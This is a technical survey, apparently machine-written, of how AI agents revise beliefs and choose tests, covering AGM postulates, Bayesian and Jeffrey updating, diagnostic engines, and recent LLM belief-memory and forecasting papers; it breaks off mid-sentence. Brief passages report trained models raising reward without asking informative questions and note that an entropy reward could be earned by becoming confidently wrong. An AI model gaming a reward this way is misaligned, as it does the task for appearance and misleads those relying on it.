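AGM doesn't determine how to revise beliefs a second time. Huber describes Sophia, who thinks that weather forecasts are never wrong and expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday. Her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched, and her belief about forecasts is the most entrenched. She learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, so she stops expecting sun on Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always reliable, but AGM doesn't determine which she should conclude, because the first revision produced a new set of beliefs without a new ranking of how entrenched they are.

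In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates to govern the new ranking. They are easiest to state for a ranking of possible situations by plausibility. When the agent learns p:

1. Situations in which p is true keep their order relative to one another.
2. So do situations in which p is false.
3. If a situation with p was more plausible than one without p, it still is.
4. If it was at least as plausible, it still is.

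Many methods satisfy all four. The table compares two that Almeida and Casals describe. Conservative revision moves only the most plausible situations where p is true to the front, while moderate revision puts every situation where p is true ahead of every situation where it is false. Lower numbers mean more plausible situations, and the agent believes whatever is true in all situations numbered 0. In each situation, at most one thing is broken.

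| Situation | Before | After the failure, conservative | After the failure, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All well, call succeeds | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| API X down, call fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network down, call fails | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Key bad, call fails | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Either way, the agent now believes that API X is down. Suppose it then learns that API X was up. Under moderate revision, it blames the network, the next most plausible cause. Under conservative revision, the most plausible remaining situation is that nothing went wrong, so it concludes that the call succeeded. The conservative agent has discarded an observation in its own log to keep assumptions it never checked, without violating any of the postulates so far.

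Moderate revision is clearly better here, but it would be risky with an unreliable source, because one false report would outrank everything the agent believed before. A third method, radical revision, permanently excludes situations in which the new information is false, which has the same drawback as giving a statement a probability of 1. Camargo argues that another method best captures the intuition behind AGM. It adds a penalty to each situation where p is false, large enough to put that situation behind every one where p is true. In this example, it gives the same ranks as moderate revision.

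### Revising probabilities

A Bayesian agent conditions on the failure, which lowers all three credences at once, so it doesn't have to pick one belief to give up. Before the failed call, its credences were 99.5% for the key, 99% for the network and 98% for API X. If these are independent and calls fail only when something is broken, the chance of a failure was 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 3.5%. Dividing the prior probability of each fault by this gives the middle column below. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because more than one thing can be broken at once.

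| Fault | Before | After the failure | After the help desk says API X is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| API X down | 2% | 58% | 45% |
| Network down | 1% | 29% | 37% |
| Key bad | 0.5% | 14% | 19% |

Conditioning can also handle a rule with exceptions. If healthy calls fail 2% of the time, the probability that nothing is broken is 36% after the failure. The agent can also revise its beliefs repeatedly, because conditioning produces a full set of probabilities that it can condition again. If two observations concern the same unchanged situation, their order makes no difference.

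The last column shows how to weight a source by its reliability. The agent treats the help desk's statement as an observation and estimates how likely that statement would be if API X were up and if it were down. Suppose the help desk hears about outages late, so it says "up" 99% of the time when API X is up and 60% of the time when it is down. Its statement is then weak evidence, and an outage of API X is still the most likely explanation. If the help desk said "up" during only 1% of outages, the probability that API X was down would fall to about 1%.

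Jeffrey's rule for uncertain observations, given earlier for two cases, extends to any list of observations E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which occurred. If the agent's new credence in each is qᵢ, then

new P(H) = Σ qᵢ × P(H | Eᵢ)

Suppose a damaged log entry leaves the agent 70% sure that API X refused the call and 30% sure that the call timed out. Only a bad key causes refusals, and only a fault in the network or API X causes timeouts. The rule then gives about 70% for a bad key, 20% for API X being down and 10% for the network being down. The rule assumes that the damaged entry changes only how likely the agent thinks a refusal or a timeout is, not what either would imply about the cause.

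Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify how to arrive at the 70%, so an agent that applies it repeatedly can make mistakes. Suppose the agent is 50% sure that API X is down, and two independent monitors, each right 80% of the time, both report that it is down. Bayes' rule raises the agent's credence to 80% after the first report and 94% after the second. If the agent instead enters 80% into Jeffrey's rule both times, its credence is still 80% after the second report, because each new figure replaces the last. The second input should have been 94%, which accounts for both reports. For separate sources, it is usually safer to model their reliability directly.

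Conditioning is undefined when the agent observes something to which it gave probability 0, because the formula for P(H | E) divides by P(E). An agent that was certain of the rule and all three assumptions therefore couldn't condition on a failed call. Rens, in *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework with an Observation Stream*, describes an earlier theory by Frans Voorbraak in which the agent holds a set of probability functions and conditions only those that give the evidence a positive probability. That doesn't help if none of them do. AGM, by contrast, was designed for evidence that contradicts what the agent fully believes, and its ranking determines what to believe next.

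The agent can mostly avoid the problem by following Cromwell's rule and never giving a possible observation probability 0. Alternatively, it can keep a ranked series of probability functions and use the first one that allows the observation. This second option combines the two approaches, but the designer has to supply both the probabilities and the ranking.

### Was the belief wrong, or did the world change?

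The belief "API X is up" might have been false when the agent last checked, at 13:20, or it might have become false since. Researchers call the change "revision" in the first case and "update" in the second, and the two follow different logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If they learn that there is a book, they should conclude that there is no magazine, but if they learn that someone has since put a book on the table, they should conclude nothing about the magazine.

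The difference affects what the ordering agent does about earlier orders. If API X was already down at 13:20 and the reply came from a stale copy of a page, an order placed then may never have gone through. If API X went down at 14:00, the earlier order probably went through.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each statement, as the date column in the agent's store does. "API X was up at 13:20" and "API X was down at 14:02" are then consistent. The agent has to give up the unstated assumption that a service that is up at 13:20 will still be up 42 minutes later. It should therefore store that assumption as a separate entry, which it can remove without changing its entries about the past.

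Kaelbling and colleagues update a belief state with an equation that accounts for change through transition probabilities, which make old evidence count for less as time passes. Rens instead gives each observation a lifespan. For example, "it is raining in Cape Town" might last four hours, after which it becomes a default assumption that newer evidence can override. Rens acknowledges that a sudden expiry is a simplification. He also proposes that when an agent is unsure whether the world has changed, it should compute both the revised and the updated probabilities and average them, weighted by how strongly the observation points to a change.

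### What the designer has to supply

The table shows what each method needs and what it concludes from the failed call alone.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's TMS | Justifications and a way to pick a culprit | One assumption is out, the other two stay in |
| ATMS | Justifications and a list of assumptions | The three assumptions can't all be true |
| AGM with entrenchment | A ranking of beliefs and a way to revise it | API X is down |
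| Conditioning | Prior probabilities and the chance of failure in each state | API X is down with probability 58% |

The ATMS needs the least information and gives the least specific answer. AGM and conditioning give more specific answers, but they use information that isn't in the observation, which the designer must obtain. For conditioning, the designer can use past calls to estimate how often API X and the network fail. The entrenchment ranking that AGM uses is harder to measure, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users or data.

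AGM and conditioning can also lead the agent to suspect different assumptions, because entrenchment measures how useful a belief is, not how likely it is to be true. Suppose the designer ranks the belief about the key lowest because fewer of the agent's other beliefs depend on it. After the failed call, the agent concludes that its key is bad and asks the supplier for a new one, even though its own credences imply an 86% chance that the old key was fine.

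## Which beliefs should the agent test on purpose, and how?

After a failed call, the ordering agent can act on its credences immediately or first run an active test, which is an action taken at least partly to find out whether a belief is true. Tests take time and some cost money, so the agent needs a way to compare them.

### Information and its value

Suppose the agent's connections have become less reliable. It now gives independent probabilities of 0.01 to a bad key, 0.05 to the network being down and 0.10 to API X being down. A call fails, and the log doesn't show how. Assume that calls fail only when at least one of these faults is present, and that only one is present now. Before the call, the probability that only the key was bad was 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.0086. The same calculation gives 0.0446 for the network and 0.0941 for API X. Dividing each by their sum gives updated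 probabilities of 0.06 for the key, 0.30 for the network and 0.64 for API X.

The agent's uncertainty about the fault is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the surprise it should expect on learning the answer. Here that is 1.17 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the average drop in entropy over its possible outcomes o:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(o) × H(after o)

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces this measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley, who also named Cromwell's rule. The value of information measures payoffs instead of bits:

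value = Σ P(o) × (best expected payoff after o) − (best expected payoff now)

A test is worth running if its value is greater than its cost.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the agent must order parts now, and nobody can repair the fault in time. Ordering from the backup supplier costs an extra $20 and requires the network but not the key. If the network is down, the order isn't sent and the delay costs $100. A person could instead phone in the order, which costs $90 in staff time. Without a test, the backup supplier has an expected cost of 0.70 × $20 + 0.30 × $100 = $44, so the agent should choose it.

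Suppose the agent first tests API X. If API X is down, the network must be fine, and the backup supplier costs $20. If API X is up, the chance that the network is down rises to 84%, and the expected cost of the backup supplier rises to $87, which is still less than the $90 cost of phoning. The agent uses the backup supplier either way, so the test is worth nothing for this order. A test of the network can change the decision, because the agent should phone if the network is down. This test lowers the expected cost to 0.70 × $20 + 0.30 × $90 = $41.

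| Perfect test of | Chance of finding the fault there | Expected gain | Value for this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | 0.06 | 0.32 bits | $0 |
| The network | 0.30 | 0.88 bits | $3 |
| API X | 0.64 | 0.94 bits | $0 |

If the agent's task is to find the fault, it should test API X first. It then needs 1.36 tests on average, compared with 1.70 if it starts with the network and 1.94 if it starts with the key. Information gain is also a reasonable guide when a belief will affect many later decisions that the agent can't list yet.

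A single result can leave the agent less certain than before. The timeout in the first example of Bayes' rule, for instance, raised the entropy from 0.2 bits to 1.5. A test can't raise the entropy on average over its possible outcomes, but *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

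### The General Diagnostic Engine

De Kleer and Williams automated this choice for electronic circuits in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987). Their program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), uses de Kleer's ATMS to record which sets of components can't all be working. It uses these sets and each component's probability of failure to work out which measurement should leave the least entropy over the possible diagnoses.

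In one example circuit, three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) feed two adders (A1 and A2). Both adders should output 12, and each component has a 1% chance of being faulty.

1. The first output is 10. It depends on A1, M1 and M2, so at least one of these is faulty. Each has a 32% chance of being the only fault.
2. The second output is 12, as expected. M2 feeds both adders, so a fault in M2 alone would probably have spoiled this output too. A1 and M1 are now the leading suspects, at 48% each.
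3. GDE recommends measuring the wire between M1 and A1. It should carry a 6 if A1 is the culprit and a 4 if M1 is.
4. The wire carries a 6, so the probability that A1 is the only fault rises to 94%.

GDE doesn't need to work out a new set of probabilities for every possible reading. De Kleer and Williams proved that it can choose the measurement that minimizes

Σ p(v) log p(v) + p(U) log m

where p(v) is the probability of reading v, m is the number of possible readings, and p(U) is the total probability of the fault combinations that don't predict any particular reading. The first term favors measurements with uncertain results. The second corrects for results that would be uncertain even if the agent knew the fault.

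The same correction matters for unreliable tests. Suppose the supplier's status page is right 80% of the time, whether API X is up or down. What the page will show is very uncertain (0.98 bits), but 0.72 bits of that come from the page's errors. Reading it gives only 0.26 bits about API X, less than a perfect test of the key would give.

De Kleer and Williams also consider a chain of four inverters, components that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Before anything has gone wrong, the best place to measure is the end of the chain, because one reading checks all four. If that reading is wrong, the best place to measure next is the middle. Similarly, an ordinary call to API X checks the key, the network and the service together, so the agent needs separate tests only after a call fails.

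GDE looks only one measurement ahead, because finding the best whole sequence takes too much computation. It also assumes that every measurement costs the same and leaves the device unchanged, that components fail independently, and that faults are not intermittent. Siddiqi and Huang, who also measure cost by the number of measurements, describe GDE's framework as the state of the art and its performance as generally good. An online service breaks most of GDE's assumptions, because calls cost different amounts, a test call can place a real order, and outages come and go.

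### Livingstone

Williams later built Livingstone at NASA with Pandurang Nayak. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes Livingstone, which has a model of each spacecraft component in its normal and failed states. One part of the program infers which state every component is in, and the other searches for the most efficient way to reconfigure the spacecraft so that it still meets its goals.

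Livingstone flew on the Deep Space One probe in May 1999 as part of the Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out the probe's activities. Livingstone tracked the commands sent to the hardware and ruled out any combination of component states that didn't fit the sensor readings (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) lists several faults that the engineers simulated in flight. In one, a camera switch appeared to be stuck on, and the Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera running. The team ended a two-day run early because two processes in the part of the software that executes plans were each waiting for the other. By then the Remote Agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives, and it met the rest in a six-hour run later that week.

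Livingstone kept GDE's use of contradictions to find faults, but it wasn't designed to choose measurements. It considered only actions that would achieve the current goal in the next step, and used whatever readings came back. According to Tech Briefs, the version on Deep Space One also tracked only one hypothesis about the spacecraft's state, while its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several. With only one hypothesis, the Deep Space One version had no competing explanations that a test could tell apart.

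### Beliefs that stop the agent from testing them

Passive tests can't correct a belief that stops the agent from collecting evidence. If the ordering agent wrongly believes that API X is broken, it uses the backup supplier and sees nothing that contradicts its belief. It would soon correct the opposite mistake, because it would keep calling API X and see the calls fail. Its false beliefs will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about options it has stopped using.

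The agent can make this mistake even with correct arithmetic if it considers only the next order. Suppose an order through API X saves $20 over the backup supplier, a failed call costs $5, and the agent has 10% credence that API X is up. The expected result of a call is 0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $5, a loss of $2.50, so the agent doesn't call. But if it has 50 orders to place and API X will stay either up or down throughout, a successful first call would lead to savings of $20 on every order. The expected gain from making that call is then $95.50.

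Looking one test ahead, as GDE does, can also fail. If the agent would go back to API X after three successful calls but not after one, a single call can't change its decision. That call has zero value of information, so the agent never makes it.

One remedy is to give old evidence less weight over time. If the agent assumes a 5% chance each hour that someone repairs a broken service, its credence that API X is down falls from 90% to 77% in three hours. At 77%, calling API X is worthwhile even if the agent counts only the benefit to the next order. Another remedy is to schedule an occasional lightweight call to every service the agent has stopped using.

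### Information self-locking

Agents can also learn not to test their beliefs. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks that require asking questions, such as diagnosing a simulated patient. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, and rewarded only the final result. Rewards often rose during training without the questions becoming more informative.

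Zou and colleagues attribute this to two skills that depend on each other: choosing informative actions and updating beliefs on the answers. If a model ignores the answers, a good question doesn't improve its result, so training doesn't reinforce asking it. If the model asks poor questions, it gets little useful evidence from which to learn updating. They prove, under several technical assumptions, that when both skills are low, one training update of size η improves them by at most about

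gain in choosing ≤ η × a × (skill at updating)
gain in updating ≤ η × (b × skill at choosing + c × skill at updating)

where a, b and c are constants that depend on the task. A model that starts with both skills near zero therefore needs many updates to escape.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, Zou and colleagues kept the questions the same but gave the answers to a better belief updater, and asking informative questions became more strongly correlated with reward. In the second, they replaced all the patient's answers with "Unknown". The untrained model's score fell from 41.25 to 30.50, but the trained model's fell only from 61.00 to 55.50, so the trained model relied less on the patient's answers despite scoring higher.

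The proposed remedy, AReW, labels each step in training. A question gets a plus if it brings out new evidence and a minus if it doesn't, and a belief update gets a plus if it moves confidence toward the right answer. Training then shifts credit from the minus steps to the plus steps within each attempt, leaving the final reward unchanged. This improved results in 27 of 28 settings. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 18 to 80 on one task of inferring a user's preferences, and from 21 to 42 on a hard troubleshooting task. On a customer-service benchmark, a larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.20 to 0.50.

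In theory, AReW helps whenever the labels are right more than half the time, with the steps suitably weighted. When Zou and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, the preference score was 65. When they flipped half, the score was 30, well above 18, even though the labels should then carry no information. Some of the differences between training runs are therefore probably noise.

Hu and colleagues reward a model for raising the probability of the correct answer. They note that a model rewarded directly for reducing its own entropy could earn the reward by becoming confidently wrong. Like AReW's labels for belief updates, their reward requires training tasks with known answers.

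### Language models that choose questions

A designer can also leave the language model as it is and put the choice of test in a separate program. BED-LLM, which Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tried on the game of 20 Questions, does this for each question:

1. The model lists people, animals or things that could be the answer.
2. The program drops any that conflict with the replies so far, and treats the rest as equally likely.
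3. The model proposes a set of questions.
4. For each question, the model estimates how likely each reply would be for every remaining possibility, and the program uses these estimates to compute the expected information gain.
5. The program asks the question with the highest gain and records the reply.

Step 4 filters out questions whose replies are uncertain but reveal little. In an example with made-up figures, the reply to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits. The entropy would still be 0.88 bits if the person's identity were known, so the reply gives only 0.01 bits of information about who the person is. Asking whether the person is European gives 0.80 bits.

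Across six older models and three kinds of target, BED-LLM won 37.4 percentage points more games on average than the same models asking questions without it. Choudhury and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks its own questions | 45% | 45% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% |
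| BED-LLM, choosing the question with the most uncertain reply | 88% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, with the model picking from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% |
| BED-LLM, without dropping conflicting possibilities | 25% | 52% |

The last row shows how much the method depends on checking beliefs against a record. GPT-4o often suggested answers that earlier replies had ruled out, even with those replies in its context. In the animal games, choosing questions by information gain from these faulty beliefs worked worse than not calculating the gain at all. A language model also gave the replies in these games. The method kept its advantage when the model replying was different from the one asking, but people may be harder to predict.

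### Language models that design experiments

POPPER, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests scientific hypotheses by trying to refute their denials. To support "gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2", it looks for something that should hold if the gene does not. One language-model agent designs the experiment, another model checks that it is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis. The program converts each p-value into an e-value with

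e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. With a permitted error rate of 10%, it declares the hypothesis supported once the product reaches 10.

For ZAP70, the first test had a p-value of 1, which gave an e-value of 0.5. The second, with p = 0.0088, raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth, with p = 0.00047, brought the product to 30.8. This total implies that the program counted the third test as a p-value of 1, which halved the product.

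Huang and colleagues prove the 10% limit from three assumptions. First, if the denial is true, the statement in each experiment must also be true. Second, the agents must choose each experiment without seeing the data it will use, and each e-value must be valid given the earlier data. Third, the decision to stop may depend only on data already used. A programmer can enforce much of this. For example, POPPER's design agent sees only descriptions of the datasets. But whether the first assumption holds depends on a language model's judgment. The relevance checker rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied, while human raters passed 77%.

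On three sets of hypotheses, POPPER's error rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, and it found between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance checker, the error rate on the second set rose from 8.2% to 34%. It was 78% when the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5, although the theorem and the formula were the same. Nine human experts performed about as well as POPPER on one set but took 9.7 times as long. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

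POPPER's agents choose experiments by judgment, without calculating the expected gain. A designer could add that calculation from BED-LLM, which has no limit on false conclusions of its own. POPPER's guarantee limiting false conclusions would still hold, provided the new method of choosing experiments met its assumptions.

### When earlier results make a test redundant

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) presents a system that searches datasets for hypotheses whose results greatly change a language model's beliefs. It measures each change from the model's original belief, without accounting for earlier findings. So if the system finds that income rises with schooling, it can still count "people with degrees earn more" as a second surprise.

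In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts judged that earlier findings had largely implied 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Agarwal and colleagues then showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. The number of surprises in 200 experiments fell 37%, from about 85 to 53. Showing the model all the earlier findings worked slightly less well and, in a longer run, used over eight times as many tokens.

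Changing the search's reward to measure surprise relative to these updated beliefs made almost no difference to what it found, so Agarwal and colleagues changed how it picked hypotheses. The new search skips near-duplicates and any hypothesis on which earlier findings have already moved the model's belief by more than 0.2. Of the rest, it prefers those least like earlier hypotheses. It found about 31% more results that were still surprising given the earlier findings.

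The same model supplies the beliefs used to guide the search and to score it, so the 31% measures what is surprising relative to that model's beliefs, which may not be what matters to scientists. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the search may pass over hypotheses worth revisiting. If an early finding is wrong, the rule that skips hypotheses the finding seems to imply also skips tests that could expose the mistake.

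### Tests that cost money or do harm

When tests have different costs, the agent should subtract each test's cost from its value, with both in the same units. If a network test costs $5 in staff time, the agent in the earlier example shouldn't run it to save an expected $3. Information measured in bits has no dollar value until the agent knows which decisions depend on it.

The agent can treat possible harm as another cost or set a limit on it, and the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent could test API X by sending the failed order again. There is a 5% chance that the first order went through and only the reply was lost, and a duplicate would cost $1,000. The expected harm is $50, so an agent that counts harm as a cost will resend the order if the test is worth $60. An agent with a 1% limit on the chance of a duplicate won't resend it, however useful the answer. It must choose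 a test that meets the limit, even if every such test yields less information.

A limit can also change the order of tests. The agent could first ask the supplier for a list of recent orders. If the first order isn't on it, the chance of a duplicate may fall below 1%, which would make resending acceptable. The limit should cover all the tests together, because small risks add up. The agent also needs accurate risk estimates, which is one reason it is hard to prove experiments safe.

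Engineers on Deep Space One faced such a limit. The original plan had the Remote Agent switch the camera off three times, but about two months before the flight, managers ruled this out because they were concerned about temperature. The engineers therefore kept the simulated switch fault active for the whole two-day run, so the software could never turn the camera off. They could still test how it dealt with a stuck switch, but not whether it could turn off a working camera. Some parts can't be tested at all without using them up. Williams and Nayak describe valves that an explosive charge opens or closes only once.

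If the agent wrongly believes that an action is dangerous, a risk limit can forbid the test that would correct that belief. The agent then has to learn from a safer source, such as a simulator or a small trial. Nayak and colleagues found over 800 bugs in six months by running the Remote Agent on simulators, but the fault that stopped the two-day run had never appeared on the ground, although the two processes involved had run there thousands of times.

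## How can a belief store be joined to a neural model?

So far the ordering agent has received tidy observations, such as a refusal or a timeout. Much of what a real agent learns arrives as text. Suppose the supplier emails, "Some customers may see delays this afternoon." Before the agent can use this, its software has to do four jobs:

1. Extract a statement, such as "API X is overloaded".
2. Judge how strongly the email supports that statement.
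3. Update the store.
4. Choose an action based on the updated store.

A neural model usually judges the evidence, because nobody knows how to write a fixed program that reads arbitrary text well. Designs differ most in whether a fixed rule, the language model itself, or a separately trained component updates the store. This choice affects what people can prove, because it is much easier to prove theorems about a short formula than about a neural network.

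### A constraint solver updates

The earliest of these systems treated language models' answers as unreliable and used a logic program to reconcile them. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence. Many answers conflicted. For example, the model answered yes to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". It also answered yes to "a poodle is a bathroom".

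BeliefBank also has 2,612 weighted constraints, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", which people selected from existing databases. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver labels every statement true or false so as to minimize the total weight of the answers it overrules and the constraints it breaks. Suppose the model says with confidence 0.9 that a swallow is a bird and with confidence 0.6 that it is a fish, and a constraint of weight 1 forbids both. The total is 1 if the solver keeps both answers, 0.9 if it overrules "bird" and 0.6 if it overrules "fish", so it overrules "fish".

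The system also puts three relevant beliefs from the store into the model's context with each new question. The model had wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the context included "a swallow is not a fish".

Accuracy, measured by the F1 score (which penalizes both false statements labeled true and true ones labeled false), rose from 69.3 to 85.8 with the solver and to 86.6 with both mechanisms. The stored beliefs satisfied about 95% of the constraints that applied to them. But the solver sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because rats have tails, catch mice and otherwise resemble cats. Each resemblance was weak evidence, but their combined weight exceeded that of a strong constraint against the conclusion. The solver also returns only true or false for each statement,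 so its output doesn't show how close the decision was.

Two years later, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which doesn't need people to supply constraints. For each possible answer to a question, the model generates premises that would imply it, then premises for those premises. REFLEX then asks the model whether it accepts each premise and inference, adds the negation of every statement, and gives the whole graph, typically over 350 nodes, to a MaxSAT solver.

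On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to 96–97%. Consistency here is the share of rules with accepted premises whose conclusions the system also accepts. Accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0% and from 80.2% to 80.0%. BeliefBank probably gained more accuracy because its constraints came from outside the model and so contained new information, whereas REFLEX's constraints come from the same model that gives the answers. In one case, the model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. To make the beliefs consistent, the solver reversed the model's correct belief that deltas can't always provide fresh water, which led to a wrong answer.

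### A fixed formula updates

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses beliefs that stop an agent from testing them. For example, an agent that notes "API X failed" after several timeouts may not try the API again. The paper's system, BeliefMem, instead stores competing conclusions, such as "API X is down" and "API X is temporarily limiting requests", each with its own probability.

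After each observation, a language model lists the conclusions that the observation supports and gives each a strength Δ between 0 and 1. The program stores a new conclusion with that figure as its probability, raised to 0.7 if it is lower and cut to 0.9 if it is higher. When an observation supports a conclusion already in the store with probability p, the program merges the two by a formula called noisy-OR:

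new p = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Δ)

The result can't go above 0.99. The formula assumes that the conclusion is false only if the old and new evidence are both misleading, and it multiplies the chances of each being misleading as if they were independent.

Independence matters because counting the same evidence more than once inflates a belief. Suppose a belief starts at 0.5 and each piece of evidence has strength 0.4. (BeliefMem wouldn't start a belief at 0.5, but the arithmetic is the same.) The log records a single timeout on five separate lines, and the program merges each line as new evidence. The first line raises the belief to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the next four raise it to 0.82, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96. The agent is now almost certain, though it learned nothing after the first line. NARS guards against this because it does not combine bodies of evidence that overlap. BeliefMem keeps references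 to the evidence behind each entry, so a designer could add a similar check.

Noisy-OR also raises the probability of whichever conclusion the language model lists, whereas under Bayes' rule a timeout can't favor API X over the network as the cause. Nous requires the probabilities of rival conclusions to add up to 1, but noisy-OR doesn't.

The program lowers its confidence in a belief only when an observation supports a different conclusion about the same thing. It then sets the old belief to 0.25 and archives its previous value, so a belief that fifty observations have raised to 0.99 falls to the same level as one based on a single observation. Liao and colleagues describe the stored figures as confidence scores, "not calibrated probabilities".

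ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks. With half of the available memory data, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of its tasks, compared with 54.0% for ReadAgent, the best rival memory system, and 22.4% for the same model without memory. On questions about long conversations, BeliefMem's F1 score with GPT-4o-mini was 42.4. The best rival, Mem0, scored 35.2 in the BeliefMem paper's tests, though its official score was 41.0. BeliefMem also corrected nearly twice as many planted false memories as a version that stored one conclusion at a time.

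Replacing the probabilities with single conclusions cut success on ALFWorld to 28.7%. This version must have been weak for other reasons as well, because ReadAgent doesn't store probabilities either and reached 54.0%. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for storing alternatives than it looks.

A design from September 2026 stays closer to Bayes' rule. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, simulate debates in which each agent's credence in a position is stored outside the language model. One round works like this:

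1. The program converts the speaker's credence into a verbal description, and the language model writes a comment that fits it.
2. A separate call to the language model reads the comment and returns a number e, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it supports the position.
3. A formula updates the credence of every listener.

The language model speaks and interprets, but only the formula can change a credence. Each agent has two counts, α for the position and β against it, and its credence is α / (α + β). The counts start at α₀ and β₀ and change as follows:

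new α = α₀ + γ × (α − α₀) + e
new β = β₀ + γ × (β − β₀) + (1 − e)

With γ = 1, this is the Beta update that the ordering agent used for successful and failed calls, except that one comment can count partly for and partly against a belief. The larger an agent's starting counts, the less each comment changes its credence. A comment scored 0.9 raises the credence from 50% to 63% if the agent starts with counts of 1 and 1, but only to 52% if it starts with 8 and 8.

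Akbar and colleagues set γ to 0.7, so an agent discards 30% of its accumulated evidence at each step but keeps its starting counts. If the less stubborn agent keeps receiving comments scored 0.9, its credence levels off at 75%, whereas with γ = 1 it would approach 90%. The researchers discounted old evidence because they wanted to simulate lasting disagreement, and without discounting every population ended up agreeing. With discounting, however, the credences are no longer exact Bayesian posteriors.

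The tests used twenty agents, an invented policy question and four language models. In one test, all the agents were easily persuaded and their average credence started at 0.50, so they should have reached agreement near 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4 and came close with GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.44, but they settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

The formula was the same every time, so the language models must have caused the difference. In another test, the scores that listeners received correlated at 0.94 or better with speakers' beliefs for all four models. Small errors, mostly in one direction, were still enough to cause the difference because each listener passed its shifted credence on to the others. Adjusting the scores to match a person's ratings of 100 comments made the scores less overconfident but didn't remove this bias. The separate store made the bias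 easy to find because the program logs the speaker's credence and the score for each comment.

### The language model updates

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which also leaves the belief update to the language model. The system forecasts the answers to yes-or-no questions about future events. Its belief about a question consists of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. At each of up to ten steps, the model reads its previous beliefs and search results, writes an updated belief, and either chooses another search or submits its forecast. The system normally averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

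Despite the system's name, Murphy calls the update "Bayesian-inspired", not exact Bayesian inference, because the model generates each new probability. In one run, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model's probability fell from 50% to 5% when it found that attempts to rename places usually fail, then jumped to 65% when it read about the US president's executive order. It stayed at 65% for seven more steps, even though the model found during those steps that the site uses fixed map images that people have to redraw. The probability dropped to 28% only when the model submitted its forecast, with no new search result. An agent using Bayes' rule would have taken the map images into account as soon as it found them. The late correction still helped, since the answer was no and the five runs' average forecast was 57%.

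Murphy tested the system on 400 questions whose answers were already known, limiting searches to material from before each forecast date. Scores are on the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50% scores 50. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 73.3. Cassi, another forecasting agent, scored 70.8, and a simple baseline that used market prices and past frequencies scored 69.9. Compared with the same search loop without a written belief, keeping one added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points lower with a written belief, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

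A designer might expect the system to do better if a program applied Bayes' rule at each step. Murphy tried this on 80 of the questions, using the same search results. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and in a separate call how typical they would be if it were no. The program then added this amount to the natural logarithm of the odds:

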